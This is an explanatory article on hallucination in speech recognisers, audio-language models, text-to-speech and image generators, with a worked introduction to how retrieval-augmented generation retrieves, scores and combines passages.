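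Another approach steers the encoder's internal activity without changing the model's weights. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) used it to cut large-v3's hallucination rate from 86.9% to 27.3%, with a small loss of accuracy on speech. When Borodin and colleagues retested an earlier method by some of the same researchers, it barely changed the rate at the recommended strength. At the strength that stopped all invented text, the word error rate on real speech was 100%.

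A model can learn to stay silent without learning when to. Zolkepli tested a Malay fine-tune of turbo whose training data included non-speech audio. It wrote words for only 9.3% of non-speech sounds, but when a speaker really said a phrase such as "thank you for watching", it recovered the phrase just 41% of the time. Zolkepli therefore added 22,845 synthetic recordings of commonly hallucinated phrases to the training data, so that the model met the same words as real speech. Compared with the original large-v3, the best version changed as follows:

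| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Words written for silence | 61.9% | 2.4% |
| Words written for real recordings without speech | 99.9% | 47.8% |
| Spoken phrases recovered | 69.8% | 82.7% |
| Word errors, clear English | 3.5% | 4.1% |
| Average character errors, 58 languages | 30.5% | 39.8% |

The last row is a serious cost for a model that people choose for its range of languages.

For long recordings, a simpler remedy is to find the speech first and transcribe only that. Borodin and colleagues tried this with turbo on 40 clips. Words invented in the gaps fell from 62 a minute to about 5, and the word error rate fell from 7.4% to 4.5%. Muting the gaps instead raised the invented words to 81 a minute, since the decoder still had to process the silence. Speech detectors also make mistakes, and Wang and colleagues cite one that classified only 61% of a set of everyday sounds correctly.

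### Current recognisers and medical notes

Many newer recognisers connect an audio encoder to a general language model. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which is about whispered speech, not OpenAI's Whisper, tested several on clips of pure noise. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2% of the clips, and Fun-ASR did so for 29.3%. These errors are rare on ordinary speech. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) gives Qwen3-ASR-1.7B a hallucination rate of 0.014% on English benchmarks, about one sample in 7,000, and 0.345% on speech that switches between languages.

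Benchmarks can hide the problem because their makers cut recordings to the parts with speech. When Zolkepli searched for large-v3's failures, he found them in 0.41% of clips from a collection of podcasts and videos cut this way, and in 54.7% of clips from an uncut collection of YouTube audio.

Uncut pauses are not the only cause. In *HALAS* (2026), Barański, Jasiński and colleagues had annotators mark words with no phonetic basis in 3,611 clips of company earnings calls. All seven recognisers they tested hallucinated, in 21% to 44% of the clips. One was Nvidia's Parakeet, a transducer, so a model that aligns its output with the sound can still invent words in difficult speech. The researchers had picked clips on which the recognisers disagreed, so these are not everyday rates. But the clips came from a pool of 57,390 segments, and even if the recognisers made no such errors in the rest, 1.3%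 to 2.6% of all segments would contain a hallucination or loop, similar to the rate in *Careless Whisper*. Many of the hallucinations were just "you" or "okay", but more than a quarter of each model's hallucinations seriously changed the meaning.

In medicine, invented text can enter a patient's record. Mei and colleagues cite a 2024 report that Nabla, a medical transcription tool built on Whisper, had processed more than 7 million visits. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that Healthwatch England, which represents patients, counted 27 AI scribes in use, none of them regulated as a medical device. A wrong drug name may be a mishearing, which resembles the sound, rather than an invention. Supplying the recogniser with rare names can help with mishearings.

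A scribe also summarises, which can introduce further errors. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a test in which Sebastian Fox and three colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. In one mock consultation, the clinician suggested a thumb splint and then settled on a wrist brace. One scribe's note recorded the splint as applied. A perfect transcript would not have prevented this error, because it would have included both suggestions.

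### Questions about sounds that are absent

Audio-language models answer questions about recordings, including music and background noise. *From Attention to Semantics* (2026) describes their usual design, which closely matches LLaVA-1.5's but has an audio encoder instead of an image encoder. Hallucination tests for these models resemble POPE. For example, a tester plays the model a street recording with no dog in it and asks whether a dog is barking.

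Many models are biased towards answering yes to yes-or-no questions. *HalluAudio* (2026) found this bias in Qwen2.5-Omni, Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio, for both speech and environmental sound, and it was strongest in questions about order and number. Some models had the opposite fault and did not confirm sounds that were clearly present.

Questions that assume something false are even harder. In *MISHAP-Bench* (2026), all ten models hallucinated in more than half of their responses to such questions about music and sound. Overall, the models did best on speech. On questions that required knowledge about the recording, Qwen2.5-Omni rarely hallucinated about sound or speech, but it abstained on about three-quarters of them.

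Some of the causes appear to be the same as in vision. Hsu, Chiang and colleagues (2025) applied contrastive decoding to audio in *Reducing Object Hallucination in Large Audio-Language Models via Audio-Aware Decoding*. This improved three models' F1 scores on absent-sound tests by 0.046 to 0.428, on a scale from 0 to 1, which suggests that the models had been relying too much on the answers that usually go with the question. As with pictures, the method cannot help when the recording itself is misleading.

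Objects in a photograph mostly occupy separate areas, but simultaneous sounds add together into one signal, so traffic noise can hide a siren. A model may also detect both a slammed door and a bark but get their order wrong. To rule out a brief sound, it has to consider the whole recording.

### Speech that loses its place in the text

Text-to-speech models can skip, repeat or invent words. Many also generate their output one token at a time, with each token representing a short unit of sound. *Taming Long-form Text-to-Speech* (2026) traced such errors in Qwen3-TTS to a few attention heads that normally move through the text in step with the speech. This alignment breaks when a passage goes wrong. A detector can measure how long the heads stay on each part of the text and, when it finds an error, roll the model back to regenerate the passage.

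*Experience-Calibrated Contrastive Decoding for Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based Text-to-Speech* (2026) describes the failure as an imbalance in which the sound generated so far outweighs the text. That would explain why repetition is so difficult, because when a sentence repeats a phrase eight times, the recent sound is much the same after the fourth repeat as after the fifth. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition, Not Length*, paired repetitive sentences with others of the same length that never repeat a word back-to-back. With six or more repetitions, six models got 18.2% of the repetitive sentences exactly right, compared with 94.3% of the sentences paired with them.

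Training can strengthen the alignment. *AlignDPO* (2026) rewarded it directly and reduced hallucination to 11.3%, from 15.0% with a similar method that did not.

To measure these errors, researchers usually transcribe the clip with a speech recogniser and compare the transcript with the text. The recogniser's own mistakes therefore affect the result. Mei and colleagues observed that Whisper sometimes drops repeated words, which would hide repetition errors that the test is meant to detect.

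*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) uses timing instead. It flags a clip that lasts more than one second per word, or more than 1.5 times as long as a human recording of the same text. The rule is cheap, but skipped words shorten a clip, so it will tend to miss them. In a manual check, 54 of 100 flagged clips contained hallucinations, as did 3 of 100 unflagged ones. If the rule flags a share $f$ of all clips, the true rate is therefore about

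$$0.54f + 0.03(1-f)$$

*Beyond the Benchmark* concludes that the share of clips flagged overstates the true rate. That holds for a system with 20% of its clips flagged, whose estimated true rate is 13%. But when only 2% are flagged, the estimated true rate is 4%, so the rule may understate the problem for the best systems.

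## Why do generated pictures get facts wrong?

An image generator, like a text-to-speech model, makes its output from scratch instead of describing something it has received. Its picture contains a factual error if it shows something real but gets a visible detail wrong. Examples include a landmark with the wrong number of towers, a flag with another country's emblem, a hand with six fingers and a diagram of the heart with two labels swapped. Sora made this kind of error when it showed the Glenfinnan Viaduct with two tracks, because the real viaduct has only one.

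A dragon above the viaduct would not be an error if the user had asked for one. Some requests call for a picture that defies common sense. In *GenOlympiad*, Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) ask generators for a football team that celebrates finishing with the lowest score. A picture of the team looking dejected would be more realistic but would not match the request.

Researchers have studied two causes of factual errors in some detail. A generator can blend real examples into something that does not exist, and it may have been trained on too few pictures of a subject to learn what it looks like.

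### Blending real cases

*Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) defines a hallucination as a sample that has practically no chance of occurring in the real data. This definition includes a six-fingered hand but excludes a flawless picture of a wild boar made for a user who asked for a Baird's tapir, a mistake that Huang, He and colleagues (2024) report in *T2I-FactualBench*. Aithal, Maini and colleagues' explanation therefore covers impossible pictures better than pictures of the wrong subject.

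At each denoising step, a diffusion model needs to know which small change would make the current sample more like real data. The score gives that direction:

$$s(x) = \nabla_x \log p(x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability density of the data at the current noise level. Learning to predict the noise in a sample amounts to learning the score.

Aithal and colleagues first used single numbers instead of pictures. They trained a model on 50,000 numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3, then generated 100 million new ones. Some fell in the gaps between clusters, where there was no training data.

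A simplified version shows why. Suppose that the real values are exactly 1 and 2, equally common, and that noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 remains in the sample $x$. The best estimate of the clean value is then

$$\hat{x}_0 = 1 + \frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-1.5)/0.05^2}}$$

This curve is almost a step. Between $x = 1.49$ and $x = 1.51$ the estimate jumps from 1.02 to 1.98, and the score from about −189 to +189. Neural networks tend to learn gentler curves. The last row of the table shows the estimate if the step is ten times more gradual:

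| Current value | 1.40 | 1.45 | 1.49 | 1.51 | 1.55 | 1.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact estimate | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Smoothed estimate | 1.02 | 1.12 | 1.40 | 1.60 | 1.88 | 1.98 |

The exact curve sends nearly every sample to 1 or 2. With the smoothed curve, a sample still near the middle in the last few steps moves toward a value such as 1.4, which never occurs in the data. Aithal and colleagues call this mode interpolation (a mode is one of the clusters).

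The researchers had designed the data, so they knew the true score. When they used it in place of the network's, no samples fell between the clusters, which is strong evidence that smoothing was the cause in this example. Interpolation also became rarer with more training data, more denoising steps and greater distance between clusters. With 25 clusters in a two-dimensional grid, it occurred only between nearest neighbours.

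Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, directly varied the smoothness of the learned score. Penalising large network weights made it smoother and produced more samples between the clusters. Training on less data had the same effect.

### From numbers to fingers

Aithal and colleagues drew small black-and-white images with three columns. The first column could contain only a triangle, the second only a square and the third only a pentagon, each with a 50% chance of appearing, so no image had two shapes of the same kind. A model trained on these images repeated a shape in about 5% of the images it generated. Here the blending seems to happen in the network's internal representation and not between pixels. In that representation, images with a square near the top formed one group, images with a square near the bottom formed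 another, and images with both squares lay in between.

They then trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands against a plain white background. It generated some hands with missing fingers and others with six to eight. They labelled 128 of the generated hands, and 40 had the wrong number of fingers. The training photographs showed whole hands in close-up, which rules out a popular explanation for these errors, that hands in ordinary photographs are small and partly hidden behind cups and other objects.

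The hands experiment does not show that interpolation caused the extra fingers, since nobody knows the true score for photographs of hands. Aithal and colleagues call interpolation a "potential hypothesis" for large commercial generators. Bhosale and colleagues found that error in the learned score accounted for 44% of the variation in hallucinated hands, so other causes could account for more than half.

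In *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues (2026) estimated how many independent ways a generated picture could change slightly and still be something the model would produce. Real hands vary in pose and skin tone, but hardly ever in the number of fingers. The estimate was higher for malformed hands than for good ones, as if the model had learned finger count as one more thing that can vary. It separated the two groups better than a filter that Aithal and colleagues had proposed, although the comparison used only 128 images and the best setting for each method.

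The earlier filter uses the model's running prediction of the finished picture, which keeps changing late in the process when the result will be malformed. It removed 80% of the bad hands and kept 81% of the good ones. Applied to the 128 labelled hands, it would cut the share of bad ones from 31% to about 10%, but would also discard 17 good ones.

A more direct remedy is to make the score less smooth. Bhosale and colleagues did this with a training penalty and reduced hallucinations by up to about a quarter. But *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models* (Chen, 2025) argues that smoothing is what allows these models to create new images. A model that learned the exact score of its training set would only reproduce the training pictures. Developers have only that set from which to learn the true score, so they can't simply remove the smoothing.

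### Subjects with few training pictures

Interpolation does not explain why a generator draws the wrong bird. For that, the number of training pictures matters more. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often thousands of concepts appeared in large training sets, requiring both the image and its caption to contain the concept. They compared these counts with the performance of 24 image generators and found a log-linear relation:

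$$\text{performance} \approx a + b\,\log_{10} n$$

where $n$ is the number of training pictures and $a$ and $b$ are constants for each model. Every tenfold increase in pictures adds about the same amount. Suppose a score rises by 5 points between 1,000 and 10,000 pictures. The next 5 points take another 90,000 pictures, and the 5 after that another 900,000. This is bad news for rare subjects, and more than two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare in the training sets.

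However, the main results for generators use an aesthetic score, and a beautiful picture of the wrong bird can score well. Udandarao and colleagues report similar trends for human ratings and for how well the picture matches the prompt, but they did not measure factual accuracy directly. They ran their strongest controls, such as removing training images that resembled the test images, on models that recognise pictures, so the relation they report for generators is only a correlation.

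They also asked three image generators to draw some of the 290 rarest concepts. The models drew the wrong bird for a chuck-will's-widow, a North American nightjar, and failed to draw an ocarina, a small wind instrument.

*How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) looks instead for a threshold, the smallest number of training images a generator needs to produce a recognisable likeness of a person or an artist's style. Aithal and colleagues cite earlier research in which diffusion models failed to learn concepts with fewer than 10,000 training images. Such thresholds are compatible with the log-linear relation, because an average over many concepts with different thresholds would rise gradually.

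Huang and colleagues provide evidence that bears more directly on factual accuracy. They replaced specific subjects with general ones in 100 prompts, for example "Basset hound dog" with "dog". The accuracy score of Stable Diffusion 3.5, an open model from 2024, rose from 65 to 85, and the score of FLUX.1 dev, a rival model, rose from 55 to 84. Part of this gain is unrelated to how often a subject appears in the training data, because a picture of any breed satisfies the prompt "dog".

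### Testing what generators know

T2I-FactualBench, a test by Huang and colleagues, covers 1,600 specific subjects, including animals, plants, landmarks, dishes and people. GPT-4o compares the subject of each picture with a reference photograph and awards a point each for shape, colour, texture and distinctive details. When the prompt simply named the subject, the seven generators, all available in 2024, scored between 26% and 56%. DALL-E 3 scored highest, but it was not tested on people because its usage policy forbids drawing them. Plants and places were the hardest categories.

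The prompts in WISE, by Niu, Ning and colleagues (2025), mostly avoid naming the subject. One asks for Einstein's favourite musical instrument, so the model has to work out that it should draw a violin. There are 1,000 prompts about culture, time, space and natural science. GPT-4o grades each picture from 0 to 2 on consistency with the prompt ($C$), realism ($R$) and aesthetic quality ($A$), and the overall score is

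$$\frac{0.7\,C + 0.2\,R + 0.1\,A}{2}$$

A beautiful, realistic picture of a piano would still score 0.3, so low scores overstate how well a model did. FLUX.1 dev scored 0.50, and Qwen-Image, an open model from 2025, scored 0.62.

Niu and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite the prompts so that they named the subject. Qwen-Image's score rose to 0.88 and FLUX.1 dev's to 0.73, so much of the difficulty was in working out what to draw. BAGEL, a model that handles both text and images, could work out some of this itself. It scored 0.52 when it drew immediately and 0.70 when it first reasoned in text, close to the 0.73 it got with rewritten prompts.

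In a separate analysis, 60% of difficult prompts remained difficult after rewriting, with a share of 43% for culture and 85% for physics. Galvanised steel in the early stages of corrosion should have white patches where the zinc coating has reacted, but models often draw ordinary red rust. When asked for a candle in outer space, they may draw a normal flame, although there is no oxygen.

### Current systems

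GenOlympiad, from October 2026, has 801 prompts that Hu and colleagues chose to be as hard as possible. The prompts cover nine skills. Those on world knowledge involve things like national flags, the time difference between two countries and current air quality. The strict score is the percentage of graded tasks in which the picture meets every requirement, and the relaxed score gives partial credit.

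| System | World knowledge, strict | World knowledge, relaxed | All nine skills, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2.5 (OpenAI) | 6.8 | 24.1 | 14.9 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.8 | 36.2 | 33.0 |
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 10.5 | 29.5 | 23.9 |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 13.9 | 27.0 | 12.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing with code | 27.5 | 46.9 | 40.5 |

These error rates do not represent everyday use. GPT-Image-2, the predecessor of GPT-Image-2.5, scored 10.2 on all nine skills in this test but 74.6 on GenExam, an earlier test with prompts from school and university subjects. Still, world knowledge seems to be improving slowly. From OpenAI's first GPT-Image model to GPT-Image-2.5, the strict score for all skills nearly tripled, from 5.2 to 14.9, but the world knowledge score rose only from 3.9 to 6.8.

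Reasoning in text before drawing helps current systems too. When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts first, the strict score rose most on those that require a calculation, from 6.5 to 55.8. Given a request for 23 dice that add up to 131, for example, the language model can do the sum in advance and tell the generator which faces to draw. But on spatial and 3D tasks, the strict score fell from 18.4 to 12.5. The quality of the reasoning also matters, since a smaller model built for rewriting prompts brought almost no improvement.

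GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest score, drew its pictures by writing web page code instead of using an image generator. This gives exact control over counts and positions, though the results were less attractive. It also had internet access, so some of its lead on world knowledge may come from looking facts up.

A rewritten prompt can specify which emblem belongs on a flag, but the carvings on a little-known temple are hard to describe well enough for a generator to draw them. Some systems therefore retrieve reference pictures before generating an image, as in *Open Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Factual Image Generation* (2025).

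### What automatic judges miss

Vision-language models grade the pictures in all three tests, and these models also make perceptual errors. Hu and colleagues compared one such model's answers with those of human annotators on 117 difficult questions, such as how many objects of a certain kind a picture contains. When the model answered directly from the picture, its answers matched the humans' on 68.4% of the questions. The match rose to 91.5% when the software first drew a box around each object or a line along each pointer, checked these marks and then did the counting or geometry in ordinary code.

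Models that judge the accuracy of generated pictures also do better with a photograph of the real thing for comparison. In T2I-FactualBench, the rank correlation between GPT-4o's accuracy scores and human ratings was 0.57 with a reference photograph and 0.44 without one, where 1 would be perfect agreement. An older automatic measure, which compares CLIP embeddings of the picture and the prompt, had a correlation of only 0.26. Even 0.57 is too low for the score to establish whether a single picture is correct.

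The choice of judge changes the scores more than the ranking, so scores from different judges are not comparable. On WISE, Qwen-Image came first with all three judges that Niu and colleagues tried, but it scored 0.62 with GPT-4o, 0.57 with a Qwen model and 0.50 with a small Gemini model.

GenOlympiad drops a task when the software cannot locate the objects it needs to check. This happens more often with weaker generators, sometimes because the objects are unrecognisable. Their scores are therefore probably too high, because some of their worst pictures are not counted.

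A checklist also finds only the errors that its questions cover. For a picture of a steam train on the Glenfinnan Viaduct, a judge might confirm that there is a train, a viaduct and the right number of arches. If no question covers chimneys, a second chimney on the engine would not affect the score.

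## How does retrieval-augmented generation work?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means fetching relevant material from an external source and placing it in the model's input before it answers. The model can then use facts it never learned in training. In the basic version, the system searches once and the model answers from the results. In many current systems, the model runs the search itself and may search several times before answering.

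### Splitting, embedding and scoring

Suppose a railway museum wants a chatbot that answers from its library, and a visitor asks, "How many tracks cross the Glenfinnan Viaduct?"

Before a user asks a question, software splits the source documents into short passages. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that gave the method its name. Splitting can remove context. A passage that begins "It has 21 arches" is hard to find if the viaduct's name is in the previous passage, so some developers add a line of context to each passage.

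An encoder then converts every passage into an embedding, and software stores the embeddings and passages in an index. When the question arrives, a second encoder converts it into an embedding of the same length. The retriever scores each passage by the inner product of its embedding and the question's, multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but those in this made-up example have three, which stand loosely for railways, quantities and leisure. The question's embedding is (2, 1, 0).

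| | Passage | Embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The viaduct at Glenfinnan carries a single line of rails. | (1, 1, 0) | 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 |
| B | Steam trains cross the Glenfinnan Viaduct in summer. | (1, 0, 1) | 2 + 0 + 0 = 2 |
| C | Running tracks are usually 400 metres long. | (0, 1, 2) | 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 |

Passage A ranks first although it doesn't contain the word "tracks". The encoders learn such matches from questions paired with passages that answer them. Developers train the encoders to score the right passage higher than the others.

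Comparing a question with millions of passages one by one is slow, so large indexes use approximate search, which examines only the most promising part of the collection. It is very fast but can miss a good passage.

### Adding keyword search

Older search engines match words. Their standard formula, BM25, is still in wide use:

$$\text{score}=\sum_{t} w_t\,\frac{(1+k_1)\,n_t}{n_t+k_1\,(1-b+b\,\ell)}$$

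The sum runs over the words $t$ in the question, and $n_t$ is the number of times each one occurs in the passage. The weight $w_t$ is large for words that few passages contain, so "Glenfinnan" counts for far more than "the". The fraction limits how much repeating a word raises the score. With $k_1=1.2$, a common setting, and a passage of average length, the fraction is 1 for a word that occurs once, 1.38 for one that occurs twice and 1.96 for one that occurs ten times. Here $\ell$ is the passage's length divided by the average, and $b$ controls how much being long lowers a passage's score.

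Suppose the three passages are of average length and the weights are 9 for "Glenfinnan", 7 for "viaduct", 5 for "tracks", 3 for "cross" and 0 for the rest. Passage A scores 16, B scores 19 and C scores 5. Passage B, about steam trains, ranks first because it shares more words with the question, although it doesn't answer the question.

Embeddings can miss exact names, codes and abbreviations that a keyword search finds at once. *Agentic Hybrid RAG for Evidence-Grounded Muon Collider Analysis* (2026) gives an example from physics, where the keyword search method BM25 is good at finding the abbreviation BIB but can't match "beam-induced background" with "backgrounds from muon decays".

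Whether trained encoders or BM25 keyword search works better depends on the questions and on the encoders' training. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, trained the encoders that Lewis and colleagues later used. The encoders' top 20 results contained the answer 9 to 19 percentage points more often than BM25's. But when Lewis and colleagues replaced the encoders with BM25, accuracy fell on ordinary questions and rose slightly on a test of factual claims, probably because the claims contained many names.

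Many systems therefore run both searches and merge the rankings. A common method, reciprocal rank fusion, scores each passage by adding $1/(60+\text{rank})$ from each list. Passages A and B each come first in one list and second in the other, so they tie at $1/61+1/62$, or 0.0325. C comes third in both and gets $2/63$, or 0.0317.

*Teaching Nemotron Greek* (2026) measured the benefit of merging encoder and BM25 results on Greek text. In the subjects its encoder had trained on, the encoder scored 0.667, BM25 scored 0.585, and merging them gave 0.680. In other subjects, BM25 outscored the encoder, with 0.644, and merging gave 0.672. The gains are modest, but merging takes few extra resources. *PILLAR* (2026) reports that the major search engines now have merged search built in, although many simple systems still use embeddings alone.

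### From candidates to a cited answer

The two encoders process the question and the passages separately. This lets software embed the passages in advance, but it also loses detail. Many systems therefore add a reranker, usually a cross-encoder, which reads the question and one passage as a single text and outputs a score. It could break the tie between A and B, because A gives a number of tracks and B doesn't. The reranker has to run again for every pair, so systems use it only on a short list. *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance* (2026), for example, passes 10 candidates to the reranker.

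Anthropic found that adding context to the passages and combining embeddings with BM25 cut the number of failed retrievals by 49%, and that adding a reranker brought the reduction to 67%.

Finally, the software combines standing instructions, the best passages with their labels, and the visitor's question into the model's input. The instructions are to answer from the passages and cite them. The model might reply that one track crosses the viaduct and add the label of passage A. It generates that label token by token, like the rest of the answer, so this process doesn't guarantee that the cited passage supports the claim.

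### A sum over documents

Lewis and colleagues did not put all the passages into one input. Their system ran the generator, a language model called BART with 400 million parameters, separately with each passage and averaged the results. For a question $x$, an answer $y$ of $N$ tokens and retrieved passages $z$, the probability of the answer is

$$p(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{top-}k}p_\eta(z\mid x)\prod_{i=1}^{N}p_\theta(y_i\mid x,z,y_{1:i-1})$$

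The product is the probability that the generator, with parameters $\theta$, writes the whole answer when it has passage $z$. The weight $p_\eta(z\mid x)$ comes from the retriever, with parameters $\eta$. It is proportional to $e$ raised to the power of the inner product, so the scores 3, 2 and 1 become weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. If the generator answers "one" with a probability of 90% given passage A, 30% given B and 20% given C, the overall probability is

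$$0.67\times0.9+0.24\times0.3+0.09\times0.2\approx0.69$$

This version, RAG-Sequence, assumes that a single passage accounts for the whole answer. RAG-Token instead averages over the passages at every token:

$$p(y\mid x)\approx\prod_{i=1}^{N}\;\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{top-}k}p_\eta(z\mid x)\,p_\theta(y_i\mid x,z,y_{1:i-1})$$

The difference between RAG-Sequence and RAG-Token matters when an answer needs facts from two passages. Suppose the answer should name two novels, and each of two equally weighted passages mentions a different one. For simplicity, suppose also that each title is one token, with a probability of 80% given the passage that mentions it and 10% given the other. RAG-Sequence gives the full answer a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8, or 8%. RAG-Token gives it (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1)², or about 20%.

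Lewis and colleagues saw something similar when they had RAG-Token write a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway. The passage that mentioned *The Sun Also Rises* had the most influence as the model began that title, and another passage did as it began *A Farewell to Arms*. After the first word of each title, the influence of the passages evened out. BART without retrieval could also complete *The Sun Also Rises* when given the words "The Sun". Apparently, the retrieved passage determined which book the model named, and the model then completed the title from its weights.

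When no retrieved passage contained the answer to a question, the system still answered correctly 11.8% of the time on a set of questions that people had typed into Google. A RAG system's answers therefore still draw on knowledge stored in the model's parameters, and errors in that knowledge can appear in the answers.

Lewis and colleagues also found that replacing the index updated the model's answers without any retraining. They built one index from Wikipedia as it stood in December 2016 and another from December 2018, then asked the model who held 82 positions, such as president of Peru, that had changed hands between those dates. The model named about 70% of the leaders correctly for either year when it used that year's index, but only 12% of the 2016 leaders and 4% of the 2018 leaders when it used the other one.

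### How the sum trains the retriever

The formula also lets developers train the retriever without anyone labelling which passage is right. Training adjusts the system to make correct answers more probable, and the retriever's weights are part of that probability. Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *REALM*, worked out how one training step changes the score of passage $z$. It pushes the score up or down in proportion to

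$$r(z)=\left[\frac{p(y\mid z,x)}{p(y\mid x)}-1\right]p(z\mid x)$$

The bracket is positive if the correct answer is more probable with this passage than it is on average. For the viaduct question, the values are:

| Passage | Retriever's weight | Probability of "one" | $r(z)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 67% | 90% | +0.20 |
| B | 24% | 30% | −0.14 |
| C | 9% | 20% | −0.06 |

The next time a similar question comes up, passage A will score a little higher and the others lower. Training raises the score of any passage that makes the right answer more likely, even if the passage isn't evidence for that answer. A passage about a different single-track viaduct would get the same increase if it also led the generator to output "one".

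If the retriever's results are irrelevant at the start of training, the generator learns to ignore them, and the retriever then gets no useful signal. Guu and colleagues avoided this by first training the retriever on a simpler task, matching sentences to the documents they came from. Lewis and colleagues started from the encoders that Karpukhin and colleagues had trained. They trained only the question encoder and the generator, since changing the passage encoder would have meant embedding all 21 million passages again. On the questions from Google, training the question encoder raised RAG-Sequence's accuracy from 41.2% to 44.0%. The gain is probably small because the encoders had already learned from labelled passages for the same set of questions.

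### Where the retrieved text enters the model

REALM uses retrieval during pretraining, before the model has learned any particular task. The training software hides words in a sentence, and the model retrieves documents to help fill the gap. For "the ___ at the top of the pyramid", a useful document would mention a pyramidion, the capstone of a pyramid. Guu and colleagues mostly hid names and dates, because a model can often guess other words from grammar alone. They also barred the model from retrieving the document that the sentence came from, because it would have revealed the missing word. Unlike Lewis and colleagues, they kept training the passage encoder, which made the index go out of date, so a second program rebuilt it every several hundred training steps.

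A kNN-LM leaves the language model as it is and changes its predictions for the next token. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, ran a trained model over a large text and stored one entry for every token in it. The entry's key is the model's internal representation of the preceding text, and its value is the token that came next. When the model writes, it looks up the $k$ stored contexts closest to the current one and checks what followed them. Contexts at a smaller distance count for more. The system then mixes the two predictions:

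$$p(y\mid x)=\lambda\,p_{\mathrm{kNN}}(y\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\mathrm{LM}}(y\mid x)$$

If the model gives the right token a probability of 10%, the neighbours give it 80% and $\lambda$ is 0.25, the result is 27.5%. The method relies on similar contexts being easier to recognise than the next word is to predict. As Khandelwal and colleagues point out, any English speaker can tell that "Dickens wrote" and "Dickens is the author of" are followed by the same words, even without knowing any of his books. On a standard set of Wikipedia articles, perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, fell from 18.65 to 16.12 (lower is better). The gains were largest for rare patterns such as names and facts. The drawback is size, because 103 million tokens of text need 103 million entries.

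*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) introduced RETRO, which retrieves longer pieces of text and feeds them into the middle of the network. RETRO divides text into chunks of 64 tokens. After each chunk, it looks up similar chunks in its database and fetches them with the 64 tokens that followed each one in its source. A small encoder processes the retrieved text, and extra attention in every third layer from the sixth onwards lets the model use it while writing the next chunk. Storing chunks instead of single tokens cuts the number of entries by a factor of 64. The database held almost 2 trillion tokens, and a search took about 10 milliseconds.

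The approach that became standard is the simplest, which is to put the retrieved text into the input ahead of everything else. Ram, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, write it as

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_\theta\big(x_i\mid[\mathcal{R}(x_{<i});\,x_{<i}]\big)$$

where $x_{<i}$ is the text so far, $\mathcal{R}$ retrieves a document for it and the brackets join the two. The model's weights stay the same. Using BM25 to fetch a new passage every four tokens, this lowered the perplexity of GPT-2 Medium, a model from 2019, from 26.3 to 21.5 on the same kind of Wikipedia test.

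Ram and colleagues argue that RETRO's changes to the architecture, and the retraining they require, had kept developers from adopting such models. Plain insertion works with any language model, including commercial ones available only through a programming interface, and a developer can replace the model or the index without changing the other. It also lets the model combine several passages through its ordinary attention. Unlike Lewis and colleagues' formula, however, it has no explicit weight showing how much the retriever favoured each passage, and any such weighting is implicit in the network's computations.

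### When the model runs the search

A single search works badly for questions that need several steps. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about the birthplace of the singer behind a perfume called Curious. A search for the words of the question may find the perfume, but the singer's birthplace is on another page, and the system needs the singer's name before it can search for that page.

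In current systems, the language model controls the search. With Anthropic's *web search tool*, the model decides from the request whether to search. It writes a query, receives the results and can repeat this several times before it answers with citations. Newer versions reduce the amount of irrelevant text that reaches the model. Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* describes how the model can write a short program to sort and filter the results instead of reading entire web pages. *OpenSaC* (2026) applies the same idea to the searches. For instance, to compare unemployment across states, a model can write one program that fetches all the figures instead of pausing to think after each one.

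*Harness-1* (2026) shows how elaborate the loop can be. The model first divides a question into separate conditions. It can then run up to five queries at once, search for an exact string, open full documents, and keep a list of at most 30 that look useful. It can also check a claim against the documents it has found. The model has up to 40 turns to do this.

### Learning to search by trial and error

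A model has to learn when to search, what query to write and when to stop. Companies could write example searches for it to imitate, but good examples are expensive. Since 2025, many researchers have used reinforcement learning instead. The model tries different searches, and training reinforces the ones that lead to correct answers.

Jin and colleagues trained small open models from the Qwen2.5 family in this way. They instructed each model to reason whenever it gets new information and to put any search query between two markers. When the software detects a query, it pauses the model, retrieves three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and adds them to the text. The model then continues, and can take up to four actions in total, each either a search or a final answer.

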